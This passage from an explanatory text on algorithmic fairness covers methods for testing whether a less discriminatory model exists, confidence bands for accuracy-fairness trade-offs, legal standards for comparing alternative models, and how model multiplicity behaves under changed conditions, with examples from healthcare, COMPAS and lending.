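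They applied it to a commercial algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in a care programme. The data covered 48,784 patients, 5,582 of them Black, and the hospital automatically enrolled the 3% with the highest risk scores. For each group, accuracy meant the average number of chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had in the following year. The candidates were random forests that did not use race. These are the averages over seven splits:

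| Average chronic illnesses among enrolled patients | Hospital's algorithm | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| White patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. The test also supported reducing the difference by up to 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group.

The hospital's algorithm predicted health costs and the random forest predicted illness, so the forest had an advantage on a measure based on illness. When Auerbach and colleagues instead measured accuracy by the health costs of enrolled patients, they could no longer show that a better model existed. The study is strong evidence that the hospital could serve sicker patients more equally, but it does not show that an algorithm that also predicted costs could have been fairer without losing accuracy.

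A negative result is hard to interpret because there may be no better model, too little data to confirm one, or a search method too weak to find one. The complete searches described in the previous section can rule out a weak search method for small classes of models. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a related test that accounts for how large an improvement must be to matter in practice.

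### Confidence bands for the trade-off curve

An analyst may want to know the smallest possible gap at every level of accuracy, instead of testing one alternative. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, show that plotting this curve from one sample can be misleading. They measured the same trained model on two random test samples from COMPAS. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve had clearly larger gaps than the other, so a reader who thought the curves came from two methods would have wrongly judged one method worse.

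A single neural network estimates the trade-off curve between accuracy and fairness, taking the weight on fairness as an extra input. Changing this weight produces models ranging from the most accurate to the most equal, without training each one separately. A separate sample is then used to put an upper and a lower band around the curve.

The upper band needs few assumptions. Suppose one setting of the network is 80% accurate on 10,000 new cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, the analyst can be 97.5% confident that its true accuracy is at least 78.6%. If a similar calculation gives 97.5% confidence that its true gap is at most 7 points, the analyst can be 95% confident that some model achieves at least 78.6% accuracy with a gap of at most 7 points. This holds even if the network is badly trained, because one example is enough to show that a combination is possible.

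The lower band is meant to show which combinations are impossible, but it can be too high if the network is badly trained, because a better model might have a smaller gap at the same accuracy. Nobody knows how much smaller, so Taufiq and colleagues estimate the difference by training a few more models separately and lowering the band if any of them beats the network. In their experiments, two extra models were usually enough, and almost no competing method fell below the band. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that the band is low enough, since all the methods might have missed the same better model.

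The bands were useful for judging methods designed to produce fair models. Across tabular, image and text data, 45% of the results from adversarial training, a popular method, were worse than the upper band, compared with 3% for the best competing method. Chance in the test sample is unlikely to explain results that far out. However, computing the bands requires a separate sample, which makes them poorly suited to small datasets. Each guarantee also applies to only one point on the curve, so an analyst who picks the most favourable point after seeing the whole curve loses some of the protection.

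### Comparing models in court

When a plaintiff proposes an alternative to a company's model, there may be no fresh data to test it on, because the plaintiff may have seen both the company's original data and the applicants the company later judged. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on the first dataset and has no gap in selection rates on the second. The rule selects everyone in the original data who had a positive outcome and everyone in the later data. It is useless, but it beats the company's model on both measures.

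A court would reject this rule at once, but a very flexible model can memorise data in a less obvious way. Laufer and colleagues propose that courts ask how well an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform on future applicants. An alternative from the same class as the company's model, such as another logistic regression, is fairly easy to compare using data. If the plaintiff offers a large neural network to replace the company's logistic regression, the network's better scores may come from memorisation, and the court has to consider how much data supported the network.

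The choice of data also affects who is at fault. Suppose a company has two models that look the same in development and picks one arbitrarily. A year of applications then shows that the other would have had a smaller gap. A plaintiff can present the other model as the better alternative, although the company had no way to know. Laufer and colleagues argue that the original data should be used to judge whether the company did something wrong, and all the data to decide what it should do next. They also warn against penalising a company for rejecting a model that later proves fairer. In most draws of their experiment on the Adult dataset with random forests, an honest search rejected such a model.

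They also examine whether a company could argue that different base rates make a gap between groups unavoidable. For two equally large groups in which 60% and 40% of people would repay, they show that a model with no gap could match the utility of the company's model unless the company's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by more than 80 percentage points. Few real lending models are that good, but the company's features may still be too weak to produce a model with no gap that matches its utility.

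A company's other defence is that finding the least discriminatory model is too hard. The problem is NP-hard even for a company that knows everyone's true probability of repaying, but such a company could still find a model very close to the best in a reasonable time. If the law ignores tiny improvements, this defence is weak, although a real company has to estimate those probabilities from a sample.

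### Random seeds and changed conditions

The discussion so far assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones. If conditions change, a larger test set from the old population does not show how accurate a model will be. Suppose one credit model uses income and another uses postcode, which predicts repayment only because rich and poor borrowers live in different areas. Both are 80% accurate. If people then move until postcode carries no information about repayment, the second model's accuracy could fall to 50% while the first model's stays at 80%.

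In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google studied realistic machine-learning systems and found that neural networks with equal accuracy on held-out data behaved very differently under stress tests that changed the conditions, even when only the random seed differed. They called this problem underspecification. In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), D'Amour connected it to Breiman's Rashomon effect and suggested using more knowledge of the subject to choose among the models.

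Apicella and colleagues later examined where such differences come from by training 100 networks for each source of randomness. They also compared networks that gave the same prediction for the same case. These networks often appeared to rely on different features, and on tabular data the differences were generally largest when the starting weights varied. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found similar differences among systems that choose a series of actions. A formal check confirmed that several systems behaved identically under the original conditions, but they behaved differently once the conditions changed.

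Hsu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion for small changes. They consider a change in who applies that doesn't alter the probability of each outcome given a person's features. If the change is small enough, every model that was within θ/2 of the best model before the change is within θ of the best model after it. But at a tolerance of two points, a group that makes up 50% of applicants could grow only to about 50.5%.

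Their experiments suggest that Rashomon sets are more stable than this guarantee. After they changed 2% of the records in four datasets, the sets of good trees were almost identical to the originals, and after they changed 6%, more than 80% of the trees remained. But a user who needs a particular fair tree cannot be sure it will remain.

Nor does the guarantee cover fairness. In the sixteen-classifier example, "a" satisfies parity because a = 1 for half of each group. Suppose a = 1 becomes more common in one group and less common in the other, while the probability of a positive outcome in each cell stays the same:

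| Property of classifier "a" | Original population | a = 1 for 60% where b = 0 and 40% where b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Features used | 1 | 1 |
| Monotone | Yes | Yes |
| Errors above the best classifier | 2 points | 2.4 points |
| Gap in selection rates | 0 points | 20 points |

The model is as simple and monotone as before and nearly as competitive, but it no longer satisfies parity. A change in treatment could be worse. If hospitals stopped sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the relation between features and outcomes would change, and Hsu and colleagues' guarantee would not apply even to accuracy.

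Testing a model on data from a later period, as Koklev did for monotone models and Rodolfa and colleagues did for separate cutoffs, can reveal some of these problems before the model is in use. Once it is in use, a lender can track approval rates by group from its own decisions and notice a parity gap within weeks. The lender cannot check accuracy until the loans come due, and then only for the applicants it approved.
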